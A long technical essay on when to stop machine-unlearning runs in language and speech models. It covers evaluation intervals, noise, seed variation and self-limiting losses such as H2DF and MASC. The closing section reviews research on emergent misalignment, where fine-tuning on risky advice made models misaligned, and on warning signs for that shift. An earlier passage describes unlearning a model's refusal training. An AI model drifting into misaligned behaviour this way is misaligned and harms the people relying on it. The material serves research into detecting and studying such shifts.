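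Gradient ascent and SCRUB both ended with 99.6 per cent error on the forgotten speakers in that experiment, while test error stayed below 7 per cent. A test of general ability would therefore have missed the overshoot. The high error also did not protect the speakers' privacy. An attack that uses the model's internal activity to detect training data scored 64.4 per cent on the forgotten speakers after gradient ascent, compared with 60.1 per cent for the original model and 52.7 per cent for the reference.

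### How far a run can go between two evaluations

A simple curve shows how a threshold can matter so little while the overshoot is so large. Let the error after t epochs be

E(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/h)) per cent

where t₀ is the time at which it reaches 50 per cent and h sets the steepness. With h = 0.2 epochs, the transition width from 10 to 90 per cent is 2h · ln 9, or 0.88 epochs. This value of h is only an illustration, not an estimate from the speech experiment.

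The odds of an error, E/(100 − E), grow by a factor of e every h epochs. They are 1.5 at an error rate of 60 per cent and 4 at 80 per cent, so the two crossings are

h · ln(4/1.5) = 0.196 epochs

apart. With one evaluation per epoch, the two thresholds choose the same checkpoint unless an evaluation happens to fall in that gap. This occurs in about one run in five. A developer who compared the thresholds in a few runs could easily see no difference at all.

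A run that is just below 75 per cent at one evaluation has odds of almost 3, so the rule doesn't stop it. By the next evaluation, a full epoch later, the odds have grown to 3 · e⁵, or about 445, and the error is 99.8 per cent. A run that crosses 75 per cent just before an evaluation stops almost exactly on target. If every timing is equally likely, the average final error is 94 per cent. It would be 90 per cent with a threshold of 60 and 96 per cent with a threshold of 80, so raising the threshold by 20 points raises the average by about 6.

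More frequent evaluations change this, as the table shows.

| Evaluations per epoch | Final error, threshold 60% | Final error, threshold 75% | Final error, threshold 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–99.6% | 75–99.8% | 80–99.8% |
| 5 | 60–80% | 75–89% | 80–92% |
| 10 | 60–71% | 75–83% | 80–87% |
| 50 | 60–62% | 75–77% | 80–82% |

The threshold determines the result to within about two points when the model is evaluated 50 times per epoch, but with only one evaluation per epoch, the result depends mostly on when that evaluation happens. The insensitivity to the threshold that Shamsian and colleagues describe would therefore disappear if they evaluated often enough to see the jump while it was happening.

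The same reasoning works for other curves. Let d be the time the metric takes to get from one candidate threshold to the other, and let k be the evaluation interval. If d is shorter than k, the two thresholds give different checkpoints with probability d/k and the same checkpoint the rest of the time. If d is longer than k, they always give different checkpoints. So the evaluation interval determines the outcome when the whole jump fits inside one interval, and the threshold determines it when the jump spans many. This applies to any setting that determines when a rule fires, including the tolerance in margin self-correction.

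One or two evaluations during the jump are not enough to control where a run stops. In the table, five evaluations per epoch give about four readings between 10 and 90 per cent, yet a run with a threshold of 60 can still end at 80. A developer can choose the worst acceptable final value, then make the interval between evaluations no longer than the time the metric takes to get from the threshold to that limit. For the curve above, with a threshold of 75 per cent and a limit of 80, this time is h · ln(4/3), or 0.058 epochs, so the developer needs 18 evaluations per epoch, or about 16 during the jump.

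### Runs in which the metric settles or moves slowly

A threshold can also make little difference because the model has nearly stopped changing. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) varies the stopping threshold of a method called SALA from 0.95 to 0.99. A higher threshold generally made the run longer, but the main measure of unlearning quality stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 for the full method. A developer who used that method could set the threshold a little too high and lose only some computing time.

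In the speech experiment, different thresholds select the same model because there are few models to choose from. With SALA, they select models with different training times but similar quality. Comparing the final readings from several runs would help tell these situations apart. If the readings are close together at an acceptable level, the choice of threshold is safe. If they are scattered, or all far past the target, the developer needs a shorter interval.

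The threshold matters most when the metric changes gradually and doesn't level off. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) removes mathematical reasoning that a model acquired through reinforcement learning. The model solved 45 of the 150 problems in the forget set before removal and 41, 37 or 28 afterwards, depending on the learning rate. At the strongest setting, it also solved fewer problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (182 out of 256, compared with 190 at the middle setting). A developer could aim for any of these levels, each with a different amount of collateral damage.

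### Intervals in published experiments

Many experiments evaluate the model too rarely to show which situation they are in. *ShadowBench* tries five learning rates for each method and saves a checkpoint after each epoch, for at most three epochs, which gives no more than 15 candidates per method. Trying several learning rates partly makes up for the long gap between checkpoints, because a different rate puts the end of an epoch at a different point in the collapse. But the 15 candidates may still not include a good model that existed between checkpoints.

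*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses checkpoints saved after every fifth of a run. It concludes that current methods either leave the knowledge recoverable or destroy the model's general abilities. That may be true, but if the collapse took less than a fifth of the run, the checkpoints could have missed a usable model partway through. Saving checkpoints more often around the collapse would distinguish the two explanations.

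Another case comes from speech synthesis, where the aim is to stop a model from imitating certain voices. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) evaluates the model after every tenth of the training run. Much of the drop in similarity to the forgotten speakers came before the first evaluation. Similarity to the speakers the model should still imitate also fell early, but improved later in training. A stopping rule based only on the forgotten speakers might have ended training at the first evaluation, before much of this improvement. A lower similarity threshold would have delayed the stop only if the threshold was below the first reading.

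### Noise around the threshold

Frequent evaluations help only if each reading is accurate enough. If a model shows the unwanted behaviour on 25 per cent of prompts, a test of 100 independent prompts has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 4.3 percentage points

A measured rate of 25 per cent is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17 to 33 per cent. The standard error is the same at 75 per cent, the threshold in the speech experiment. A word error rate based on 100 words would be even less certain, because errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings.

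The effect of a measurement error on the stopping time depends on how fast the metric is changing. At 75 per cent, the curve from the previous example is rising at 94 points per epoch, so an error of 4.3 points corresponds to 0.046 epochs. This is negligible with one evaluation per epoch. With 18 evaluations per epoch, it is most of the interval between evaluations. The developer would need about 300 prompts per evaluation to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. In a gradual run where the metric changes by one point per evaluation, an error of 4.3 points can move the stop by four evaluations or more.

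Noise also limits how precisely a developer can set a target. In the mathematics experiment, the standard error on 37 correct answers out of 150 is about five answers, so the difference between 37 and 41 could be due to chance. Using the same problems for both models makes the comparison more reliable, but it doesn't show how well either model would do on new problems.

Thresholds near zero need a different calculation of uncertainty. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) warns that the usual normal approximation may be unreliable for rates near 0 or 1, and suggests Wilson intervals as one alternative. If none of 100 prompts reveals the behaviour, the simple standard error is zero, which would suggest certainty, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7 per cent. If two prompts do, the interval runs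 from 0.6 to 7.0 per cent, so that result can't establish that the true rate is below a threshold of 2 per cent.

Requiring r crossings in a row guards against accidental stops but delays the stop by r − 1 intervals. With one evaluation per epoch and a threshold of 75, requiring two crossings makes the final error in the speech example at least 99.8 per cent. With 50 evaluations per epoch, the final error is between 79 and 80 per cent even when three crossings are required. A developer with saved checkpoints can avoid the delay by pausing at the first crossing and testing that model on fresh prompts. If the result holds up, the model doesn't need further training.

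### Variation between runs

Two runs with the same settings can cross the threshold at different times. Di Gennaro and colleagues report that, across seeds, margin self-correction took 80.4 ± 6.5 steps to trigger its stopping rule on TOFU and 69.3 ± 16.7 on the MUSE news articles, but 40 every time on the MUSE books. On the news articles, a fixed number of steps based on one earlier run could easily be wrong by a quarter.

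Small differences between models can grow during the run. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this happens in linear regression with gradient ascent. If two models have weights that differ by Δ before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

(I + (2η/n) XᵀX)^t · Δ

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and X contains the n forget examples. The part of Δ that affects predictions on those examples grows exponentially. If it grew by 10 per cent per step, it would double about every seven steps.

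They then fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders and unlearned the safety dataset, which had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9, 7.2, 8.2 or 2.9 when the safety data had come first, second, third or last, respectively. The same number of steps produced very different amounts of forgetting. The spread is probably larger than it would be between seeds alone, because the models differed in training order as well as in their resulting weights.

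A threshold adjusts to such differences because stopping depends on the metric rather than the number of steps. With a long evaluation interval, however, much of the variation returns. Two speech runs with nearly identical curves end almost 25 points apart if one crosses 75 per cent just before an evaluation and the other just after it.

A developer might try to measure this variation with practice runs. Lanyon and colleagues show that repeating the removal run from the same starting model is often not enough. They trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and unlearned each one with ten more. If I is the number of original models and J the number of removal runs on each, the variance of the average result is

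(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train comes from differences between the original models and σ²_unlearn from randomness in the removal runs. For one method, UNSIR, these variances in forget-set accuracy were on average 38.6 and 22.9, in squared percentage points. Ten removal runs on one model leave a standard deviation of 6.4 points in the average, while one run on each of ten models leaves 2.5. The developer releases only one model and may not care how others would have behaved. But anyone who copies a threshold or interval from another model should expect this variation. Trying several starting models is feasible in small experiments, since Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to fine-tune a model with a billion weights on TOFU.

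### Getting closer to the target

The most direct remedy is to evaluate more often, but the cost depends on the metric. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) puts the cost of using a language model to judge answers at about 180 dollars per final evaluation. Running 18 of these per epoch for 30 epochs would cost about 97,000 dollars. The researchers tune their methods with a cheaper measure and keep the expensive evaluation for the final results. A developer can do the same during a run, as long as the cheaper measure jumps no later than the expensive one.

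Lowering the learning rate spreads the jump over more steps. *CRFU* (2025), a method for image classifiers, has a setting called the unlearning rate that controls the strength of the forgetting term in the loss. The experimenters trained past their usual threshold to compare values of this setting. Accuracy dropped quickly at the full rate, but a lower rate slowed the drop and gave them more time to notice it and stop.

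A developer who lowers the learning rate needs to let the run continue for more steps, until it reaches the threshold. *LEGATO* (2026), which removes a person's identity from a model, includes a theorem about runs with a fixed number of steps. Under mild assumptions, an intermediate step size best balances forgetting and retention, because with very small steps the model forgets too little.

Using the lower rate from the beginning would be wasteful, but a developer who waits for a crossing may miss the jump. Replaying from the last checkpoint before the crossing at the lower rate solves this. The table compares the options for the speech example when the crossing comes in epoch 20, assuming that dividing the learning rate by ten makes the curve ten times wider.

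| Approach | Evaluations | Epochs of training | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation per epoch | 20 | 20 | 75–99.8% |
| Ten evaluations per epoch throughout | up to 200 | up to 20 | 75–83% |
| A tenth of the learning rate after epoch 19 | up to 29 | up to 29 | 75–83% |
| Replay from epoch 19, ten evaluations per epoch | up to 30 | up to 21 | 75–83% |
| Replay from epoch 19 at a tenth of the learning rate | up to 30 | up to 30 | 75–83% |

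The third approach requires the developer to know at epoch 19 that the jump is about to happen. Without that knowledge, replaying at the original learning rate is the way to get the smaller overshoot with the least compute. The replay doesn't have to match the first run exactly, because the developer evaluates it along the way and can stop wherever it crosses the threshold. This helps when gradient checkpointing makes runs hard to reproduce. Scholten and colleagues had that problem, and they recommend avoiding gradient checkpointing or testing its effect.

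When the jump lasts only a few steps, the developer needs smaller steps, because they can't evaluate the model more than once per step. If h is one step, a model just below 75 per cent can reach 89 per cent at the next step. At a tenth of the learning rate, it would reach only 77 per cent.

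## Training objectives that switch themselves off

The rules described so far leave the training loss unchanged and only set when the run ends. A developer can also change the loss so that an example stops contributing to the training updates once the model has forgotten it well enough. In principle, the model then changes more slowly as it nears the target, and stopping a little late does less harm.

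NPO only partly switches itself off, because its weight on a text shrinks as the text becomes less probable but never reaches zero. Wang and colleagues apply a similar correction to single tokens, multiplying each token's term in the gradient-ascent loss by p^α, where p is the token's current probability and α is a positive constant. They compare the effect to early stopping. *CALIBURN* (2026) also gives smaller weights to tokens that are already improbable under the model. Two other methods put an explicit target into the loss. Once a text's loss has risen too far, H2DF pushes it back down, while margin self-correction (MASC) stops pushing it up and uses nearly the same condition to end the run.

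### A target band from unseen text

*H2DF* gives each forget example its own target range for the loss, based on text that the model has never seen. Let s_i be the average loss per token on forget example i. Before the run, the developer measures the original model's loss on the forget set and on a calibration set of comparable unseen examples. The method groups the calibration examples by features such as length and subject, finds the group that matches example i, and takes two quantiles of that group's losses as the lower limit a_i and the upper limit b_i. For the MUSE news articles, the quantiles are the 50th and 90th percentiles, so a_i is the median loss on comparable unseen text. Both limits stay fixed during the run.

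The loss for example i is

h(a_i − s_i) + γ · h(s_i − b_i), with h(u) = τ · log(1 + e^(u/τ))

The function h is a smooth hinge. It is close to zero when u is well below zero and close to u when u is well above zero. The constant τ sets how gradual the bend is, and γ sets the strength of the upper limit. Differentiating with respect to s_i gives the strength with which training raises the loss on this example:

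push = σ((a_i − s_i)/τ) − γ · σ((s_i − b_i)/τ)

Under gradient ascent, the push is always 1. The table shows the push for a band from 1.4 to 2.2, with the values used on MUSE (τ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5).

| Average loss | Typical probability per token | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | −0.48 |

If nothing else affected an example, its loss would settle at about 1.9. Without the upper limit (γ = 0), the push would fade above a loss of 1.4 but never turn negative.

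The formula limits the incentive to raise the loss but not how much the loss changes. Where the model is very sensitive to its weights, even a weak push can change the loss a lot. AdamW also averages recent gradients, so it keeps moving the weights in the old direction for several steps after the push ends.

### Why the band still needs a stopping rule

*H2DF* tests the upper limit on the MUSE news articles in runs of 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of 200 forget examples that fall below, inside and above their bands. The run in the last row also trains occasionally on the retain set.

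| Version | Step | Below | Inside | Above | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 40 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 1.60 |
| Both limits | 50 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 56.0 | 1.85 |
| Lower limit only | 40 | 43.5 | 9.5 | 47.0 | 1.79 |
| Lower limit only | 50 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 79.5 | 2.17 |
| Both limits, with retain data | 50 | 90.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 1.20 |

The upper limit reduced overshoot at both steps, but the stopping step mattered more. Stopping at step 50 with both limits left more examples above the band, and a higher retain loss, than stopping at step 40 with only the lower limit. The paper lists a 25-step warm-up followed by a cosine decay of the learning rate. If the decay reached zero at step 50, the last ten steps contributed only about 5 per cent of the run's summed learning rate, yet the share of examples above the band almost doubled.

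Few examples ended up inside their bands in any version. The bands were set so that about 50 per cent of comparable unseen texts would fall below them, 40 per cent inside and 10 per cent above. At step 40, the run with both limits had three times the expected share of examples above their bands and less than a third of the expected share inside.

The likely reason is that the switch works on one example at a time, while each update changes the whole model. The runs used four examples per step, so 50 steps covered at most 200 examples, and the full evaluation used 888. Many of the examples above the band had probably never been in a batch, so their upper limits could not have pulled them back.

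*H2DF* therefore adds a checkpoint rule, which picks the saved model where the share of examples below a_i is closest to half. This matches the distribution expected for unseen text, but the rule conflicts with the loss, which pushes every example above a_i. At the chosen checkpoint, the loss is still pushing up about half of the examples, so the objective has not switched itself off.

The right step to stop at also varied between seeds. For seed 42, the rule gave step 40, and by step 50 more than half of the examples were above the band. For seed 43, it gave step 50, when 93 per cent of the examples were still below the band. Stopping both runs at step 50 would have removed too much in the first and almost nothing in the second.

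The band doesn't protect retained ability either. In the full evaluation of the model chosen for seed 42, average loss rose from 0.58 to 1.56 on the forget set and from 0.76 to 1.67 on the retain set. Factual knowledge fell from 64.1 to 45.8 on the forget set and from 54.1 to 38.7 on the retain set. On TOFU, H2DF with a retain batch every tenth step did about as well as GradDiff, which uses one at every step. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of H2DF's forget loss was 0.05, compared with 0.20 for gradient ascent. This suggests that H2DF runs are steadier, though three seeds are few and the retain batches may explain part of the difference.

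### Calibration data that do not match

The limits are only as good as the unseen examples behind them. If a group contains n examples, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which *H2DF* cites, says that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated distribution is nowhere further from the true one than

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.14, so the estimated median could be anywhere from the 36th to the 64th percentile. More examples narrow the range but can't correct for calibration texts that are harder or easier than the forget set.

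The method also allows matching by the original model's loss, but targets set this way would be too low. A memorised text has a low loss because the model has seen it, so the unseen texts that match it are unusually predictable. Coarse groups reduce this bias. On TOFU, the method also requires the loss on each example to rise by at least 0.5.

### Margin self-correction

Di Gennaro and colleagues apply the switch to single tokens. For each position in a forget text, MASC compares the original token's logit z(y), which is its score before the softmax, with the logits of the k strongest alternatives:

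m = β · z(y) − log Σ exp(β · z(v)), summed over the k alternatives v

This quantity is the margin, m. With β = 1, σ(m) is the probability the original token would have if the model had to choose between it and those alternatives. A token violates the condition if this probability is above a threshold ρ, or equivalently if m is above log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Suppose the original token has a logit of 12 and its two strongest alternatives have logits of 10 and 9. The margin is 1.69 and the restricted probability is 0.84, which is above the allowed threshold of 0.7. If training lowers the first logit to 10.5 without changing the others, the restricted probability falls to 0.55, which is below the threshold.

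The forget loss for a token is

[m − (log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) − η)]₊ / η

where [u]₊ is u if u is positive and zero otherwise, and η is a small safety buffer. While a token is above the buffered threshold, training lowers its logit with constant strength and raises the logits of its alternatives. Below that point the token has no direct effect at all. With the TOFU settings, ρ = 0.7 and η = 0.25, the push ends at a restricted probability of about 0.65. A second term in the loss penalises departures from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

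*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) had already proposed a bounded loss that compares the original token with the highest-scoring alternative. MASC adds a stopping rule. It samples 8 to 16 sequences from the forget set, excluding the current batch, and calculates the violation rate, which is the average share of their tokens that violate the condition. Training stops the first time this rate is at or below a tolerance α. The check needs one pass through the model and no generated text. In MASC runs on TOFU, the violation rate closely tracked the standard measures of forgetting and retained ability, and changing the tolerance changed the balance between the two.

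With so few sequences, the measured violation rate is noisy. If the rate varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error is 7 points with 8 sequences and 5 with 16.

### What the bound guarantees

The condition limits how often the model can reproduce a text word for word. If at most a share α of the T tokens in a text violate it, and β = 1, then

probability of exact reproduction ≤ ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉

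where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof is short. The full vocabulary contains more competitors than the k alternatives, so a token's true probability can't exceed its restricted probability. Each passing token therefore contributes a factor of at most ρ, and each violating token a factor of at most 1.

For a 20-token answer with the TOFU values ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.475, at least 11 tokens must pass, so the bound is 0.7¹¹, or about 2 per cent. For the MUSE books, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.5¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. Even a 2 per cent leak is substantial if somebody can ask many times.

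The stopping rule checks only the average over a small sample, so it doesn't establish the bound for every text. A sample whose average is 47.5 per cent can include a text in which 95 per cent of the tokens violate the condition. If that text has 20 tokens, its bound is only 70 per cent.

The bound is also limited to sampled answers and does not cover greedy decoding. A token with a restricted probability of 0.69 passes but is still the most likely token. If every token in a long passage had that value, greedy decoding would reproduce the passage every time, even though sampling would almost never do so. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover paraphrases either.

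### Times and results

MASC took fewer seconds than any of the six methods Di Gennaro and colleagues compared it with, even counting its checks on the violation rate.

| Benchmark | MASC | Fastest other method | Slowest other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 88 | 305 | 983 |
| MUSE news | 139 | 183 | 4,063 |
| MUSE books | 65 | 290 | 2,648 |

The fastest alternative on MUSE, gradient ascent, destroyed the retained knowledge, and the fastest on TOFU, RMU, removed very little. The other methods' times also leave out checkpoint testing. MASC trained only LoRA adapters, but it still took only 141 seconds on TOFU when Di Gennaro and colleagues trained all the weights.

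On the MUSE books, the final model scored 30.9 for factual knowledge on the forget set, close to the retrained reference's 30.3. On the retain set, it scored 65.3, compared with the original model's 69.1.

On the news articles, the score on the forget set fell to 19.4, 13 points below the reference, and retained knowledge fell from 54.9 to 23.1. Every other method that hadn't collapsed completely scored at least 34 on retained knowledge. The tolerance was 0.55, the loosest of the three benchmarks, so a loose tolerance does not by itself prevent overshoot.

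On TOFU, the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.37 on the forget set, close to the reference's 0.40. But the standard deviation across seeds was 0.14, compared with at most 0.03 for any other method. The average probability of the correct answers was 0.33, more than twice the reference's 0.15.

The stopping step had a standard deviation of about 8 per cent across runs, and varied much less than the amount of forgetting. An experiment with different numbers of alternatives suggests why.

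| Alternatives k | Step at which the run stopped | Overlap with correct answers | Probability of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 76 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

More alternatives make the condition easier to satisfy, because their combined score is higher even if the original token's logit hasn't changed. The run therefore stops earlier and removes less. Overlap differs by more than 30 points between the stops at steps 74 and 82. These are separate runs with different losses, so they aren't points on a single curve, but they are consistent with overlap falling steeply when the stopping rule takes effect. If so, a difference of a few steps between seeds would produce the wide spread.

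The overall general-ability score on TOFU rose from 0.63 to 0.67, but the probability the model assigned to correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.83.

### Why the signal did not transfer

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested whether the violation rate could also be used to stop GradDiff and SimNPO. On TOFU, with the same number of forget tokens for each method, the rate fell steadily with MASC but stayed near its initial value with the other two, so the rule would not have stopped them.

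They say this is because the other methods aren't designed to lower this rate. Gradient ascent pushes down a token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a memorised token with p = 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one that has already fallen to p = 0.1 gets 0.9. Most of the push therefore goes to tokens that no longer violate the condition. MASC pushes every violating token equally and doesn't push tokens that are safely below the threshold. SimNPO changes the strength of the push for a whole text but distributes it among the tokens as gradient ascent does.

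A text can therefore become very improbable while most of its tokens remain dominant. Suppose two tokens in a 20-token answer fall to a probability of one in ten million and the other 18 stay at 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.2 per token, which looks like substantial forgetting, but the violation rate is still 90 per cent. H2DF's band has the same weakness because it uses the average loss over a text. Two tokens with a loss of 14 each would bring a 20-token answer to the lower limit of 1.4.

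Despite this comparison, the violation rate may still be useful for other methods. GradDiff's full runs took about ten times as long as MASC's, so at the same number of tokens, the model trained with GradDiff may not have forgotten much yet. Tracking its violation rate to the end of the run would show whether the rate falls, and whether it does so before or after the damage.

A low violation rate also doesn't show that the model has forgotten the right things, because the condition treats a name and an ordinary connecting word alike. *Learning What to Forget* reports that how much a token's push has faded is a poor guide to whether the token carries the knowledge being removed, although the fading keeps the loss bounded.

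### Adding a limit for retained ability

The loss of retained knowledge on the news articles shows a gap in MASC's stopping rule, which depends only on the forget set even though the training loss includes a retain term. If retained knowledge collapses first, the run continues until the violation rate reaches its tolerance. The developer also has to choose that tolerance, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across the three benchmarks. Finding it for a new dataset probably takes trial runs with full evaluations, which would use up some of the time saved.

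A switch can work on the retain side too. *EvoMU* (2026), which searches for loss functions automatically, found one for the MUSE books with the term

α · max(log π_ref(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x), 0)

for each retained text, where α is a weight rather than a tolerance. The term is zero as long as the text is at least as probable as it was under the original model. Its forget term is ordinary gradient ascent with a weight of 0.7, however, so that part never switches off.

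Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, combine switches on both sides. Their forget loss for a token is

max(0, τ · log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's predictions at that position, V is the size of the vocabulary and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. With 32,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, the push stops when the predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among about 180 tokens. Before every forgetting step, the method takes several repair steps on the retain set. A multiplier like that of Entesari and colleagues enforces a budget for the retain loss, but it falls much more slowly than it rises.

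They removed these parts one at a time on the MUSE books, with one seed. The scores measure factual knowledge out of 100.

| Version | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.0 | 65.8 |
| No entropy limit (τ = 1) | 16.1 | 60.4 |
| No retain budget | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Gradient ascent as the forget loss | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Neither the bounded forget loss nor the budget prevented collapse on its own. The limit at which the push becomes exactly zero mattered less, because entropy has a maximum even without it. The full method also left far less knowledge of the books than the reference's 30.3, so high entropy can't replace a calibrated target.

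The run ends when the smoothed change in the forget loss drops below a fraction of its earlier peak. This rule could end the run too early if the loss moves a little at first and then stays flat for a long time before falling suddenly.

### When the push ends too early

Data may still influence a model after the loss has stopped changing it. After MASC on TOFU, a statistical test still distinguished the model from the retrained reference. The average p-value was about 0.0000003, much better than for any other method in the comparison but far below the 0.05 needed to pass. After H2DF on the news articles, a loss-based membership attack scored 0.95, compared with 0.98 before the run and 0.5 for guessing.

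The problem gets worse if the retain term balances a fading forget loss too early, as Yin and colleagues argue and as the last row of the H2DF table suggests.

Their remedy was to train an already unlearned model for another 80 steps with a term that grows with the gap between its margins and those of the reference. They then retrained the models on 20 forget examples and measured how well the models answered other questions about the forgotten authors. Averaged over 14 methods, the 80 extra steps lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 0.41 to 0.18, but they also lowered general ability from 0.27 to 0.11.

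Stopping this extra training at a target margin didn't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues tried three targets on models from five unlearning methods. With GradDiff, general ability was zero at all three targets, compared with 0.11 after the full 80 steps. With NPO, it was between 0.18 and 0.24, compared with 0.21 after the full 80 steps. They conclude that the damage to the GradDiff model came from pressure on the wrong tokens, which a better stopping point can't fix, rather than from training for too long.

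Later training can also undo the forgetting. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that their method holds up well against rephrased questions but does worse when an attacker retrains the model on the forget set. They suspect that training stops once it has done just enough to remove the text, leaving no safety margin.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, build such a margin into the switch. They work with knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and other entities as lists of numbers and score possible facts about them. A higher score means that the model believes a fact less. The loss for a forgotten fact is

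[t − min(current score, predicted score after later training)]₊²

where t is the target. The push ends only when the fact would stay forgotten after an estimated round of ordinary training on other facts. Compared with the strongest existing method for these models, this reduced the recovery of forgotten facts, beyond what a retrained model would recover, by 46 to 63 per cent on one dataset and 50 to 82 per cent on another. The prediction is practical because each fact's score depends on only three lists of numbers. In a language model, one text can depend on billions of weights, so the same calculation would be much harder.

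## Whether the jump can be seen coming

A developer who knew the target metric was about to collapse could start evaluating more often. Knowing this requires a warning sign, a quantity that changes measurably before the target metric does. Most research on warning signs is about models that are learning a behaviour, and very little is about removal runs.

### What a usable warning sign has to do

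If the developer checks a warning sign only at scheduled evaluations, the sign must change more than one evaluation interval before the target metric does. Otherwise, both can change between the same two evaluations. If the developer checks it at every training step, a lead of a few steps is enough, but each check must take almost no extra computation. The training loss and the size of the gradient meet this requirement because training already computes them.

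The sign also has to be absent when no jump is coming. In a removal run, each false alarm leads to one full evaluation, so one false alarm every 100 steps adds about as much work as a fixed schedule of one evaluation every 100 steps.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested warning signs against both requirements. Howe trained 30 small language models with the same settings and different seeds until they learned to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. The ability appeared abruptly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. It relies on an attention head that looks at the previous token, and an alarm on that head went off a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. An alarm on the training loss, set at the best possible threshold, predicted the order in which the models would acquire the ability equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both alarms. But the loss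 alarm's median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it was 25 steps late. A sign can therefore correlate closely with the timing of a jump without giving useful notice.

To count false alarms, Howe trained other models that could never acquire the ability, for example because their training text contained no repetition. The alarm stayed silent in all ten runs. Howe then used an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for its own sake, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where the ability could not form. Requiring a partial improvement in behaviour at the same evaluation removed these false alarms. Ten silent runs are still limited evidence, because an alarm with a 26 per cent chance of going off falsely in each run would stay silent in all ten about one time in twenty.

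For a removal run, a suitable control would be a run whose learning rate is too low for the target metric ever to collapse.

### Gradient size

In theory, gradient ascent should give some warning. In the earlier two-class example, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The table tracks that run, starting from p = 0.99.

| Step (approximate) | Probability | Gradient, relative to the start | Loss |
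|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 510 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 820 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 920 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,030 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 1,060 | 0.10 | 90 | 2.30 |

The gradient reaches five times its starting size about 100 steps before the probability drops to 0.9. The loss on the forget set has also risen fivefold by then, so tracking the gradient adds little to tracking the loss. There will probably be less warning in real runs, because AdamW enlarges the small early steps and the gradient varies from batch to batch. With NPO, the gradient should rise and then shrink again as its weight W falls, while in refusal training it shrinks as the model learns to refuse.

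### The dispute over emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for a gradient peak comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025 Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller models and with much smaller adapters than earlier experiments had used. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they got it with as little as a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter adds only one direction to the layer's output, so experimenters can follow how that direction turns during training. If v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t, they can measure the turn over s steps on either side as the cosine of the angle between

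v(t + s) − v(t) and v(t − s) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. Turner and colleagues found that the vector turned sharply and the gradient peaked, and interpreted this as a phase change inside the model.

A peak in the gradient could serve as a warning if the behaviour changed after it. Arnold and Lörch compared the timing of the two in 2025, and Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, reports that the behavioural transition in their experiments came after the gradient peak. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour that Arnold and Lörch measured, and that it degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. The gradient peak may therefore mostly reflect the change in style. A developer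 also can't recognise a peak until the gradient has started to fall, which shortens the warning.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce these signatures in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about personal finance, each with a risky and a safe answer, and alternated between the two kinds of answer over three phases. They used a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, and saved each one every five steps. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the misaligned answers.

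The risky answers made the model misaligned, but the gradient showed no clear peak except one near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious. The rank-1 adapter also turned sharply near step 200 in the first phase, without a matching change in misalignment. In later phases it turned back and forth many times, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. Using these turns as a warning would have produced repeated false alarms.

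The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is itself brittle. One phase of safe training had seemed to protect the model against further misalignment, but this protection also disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

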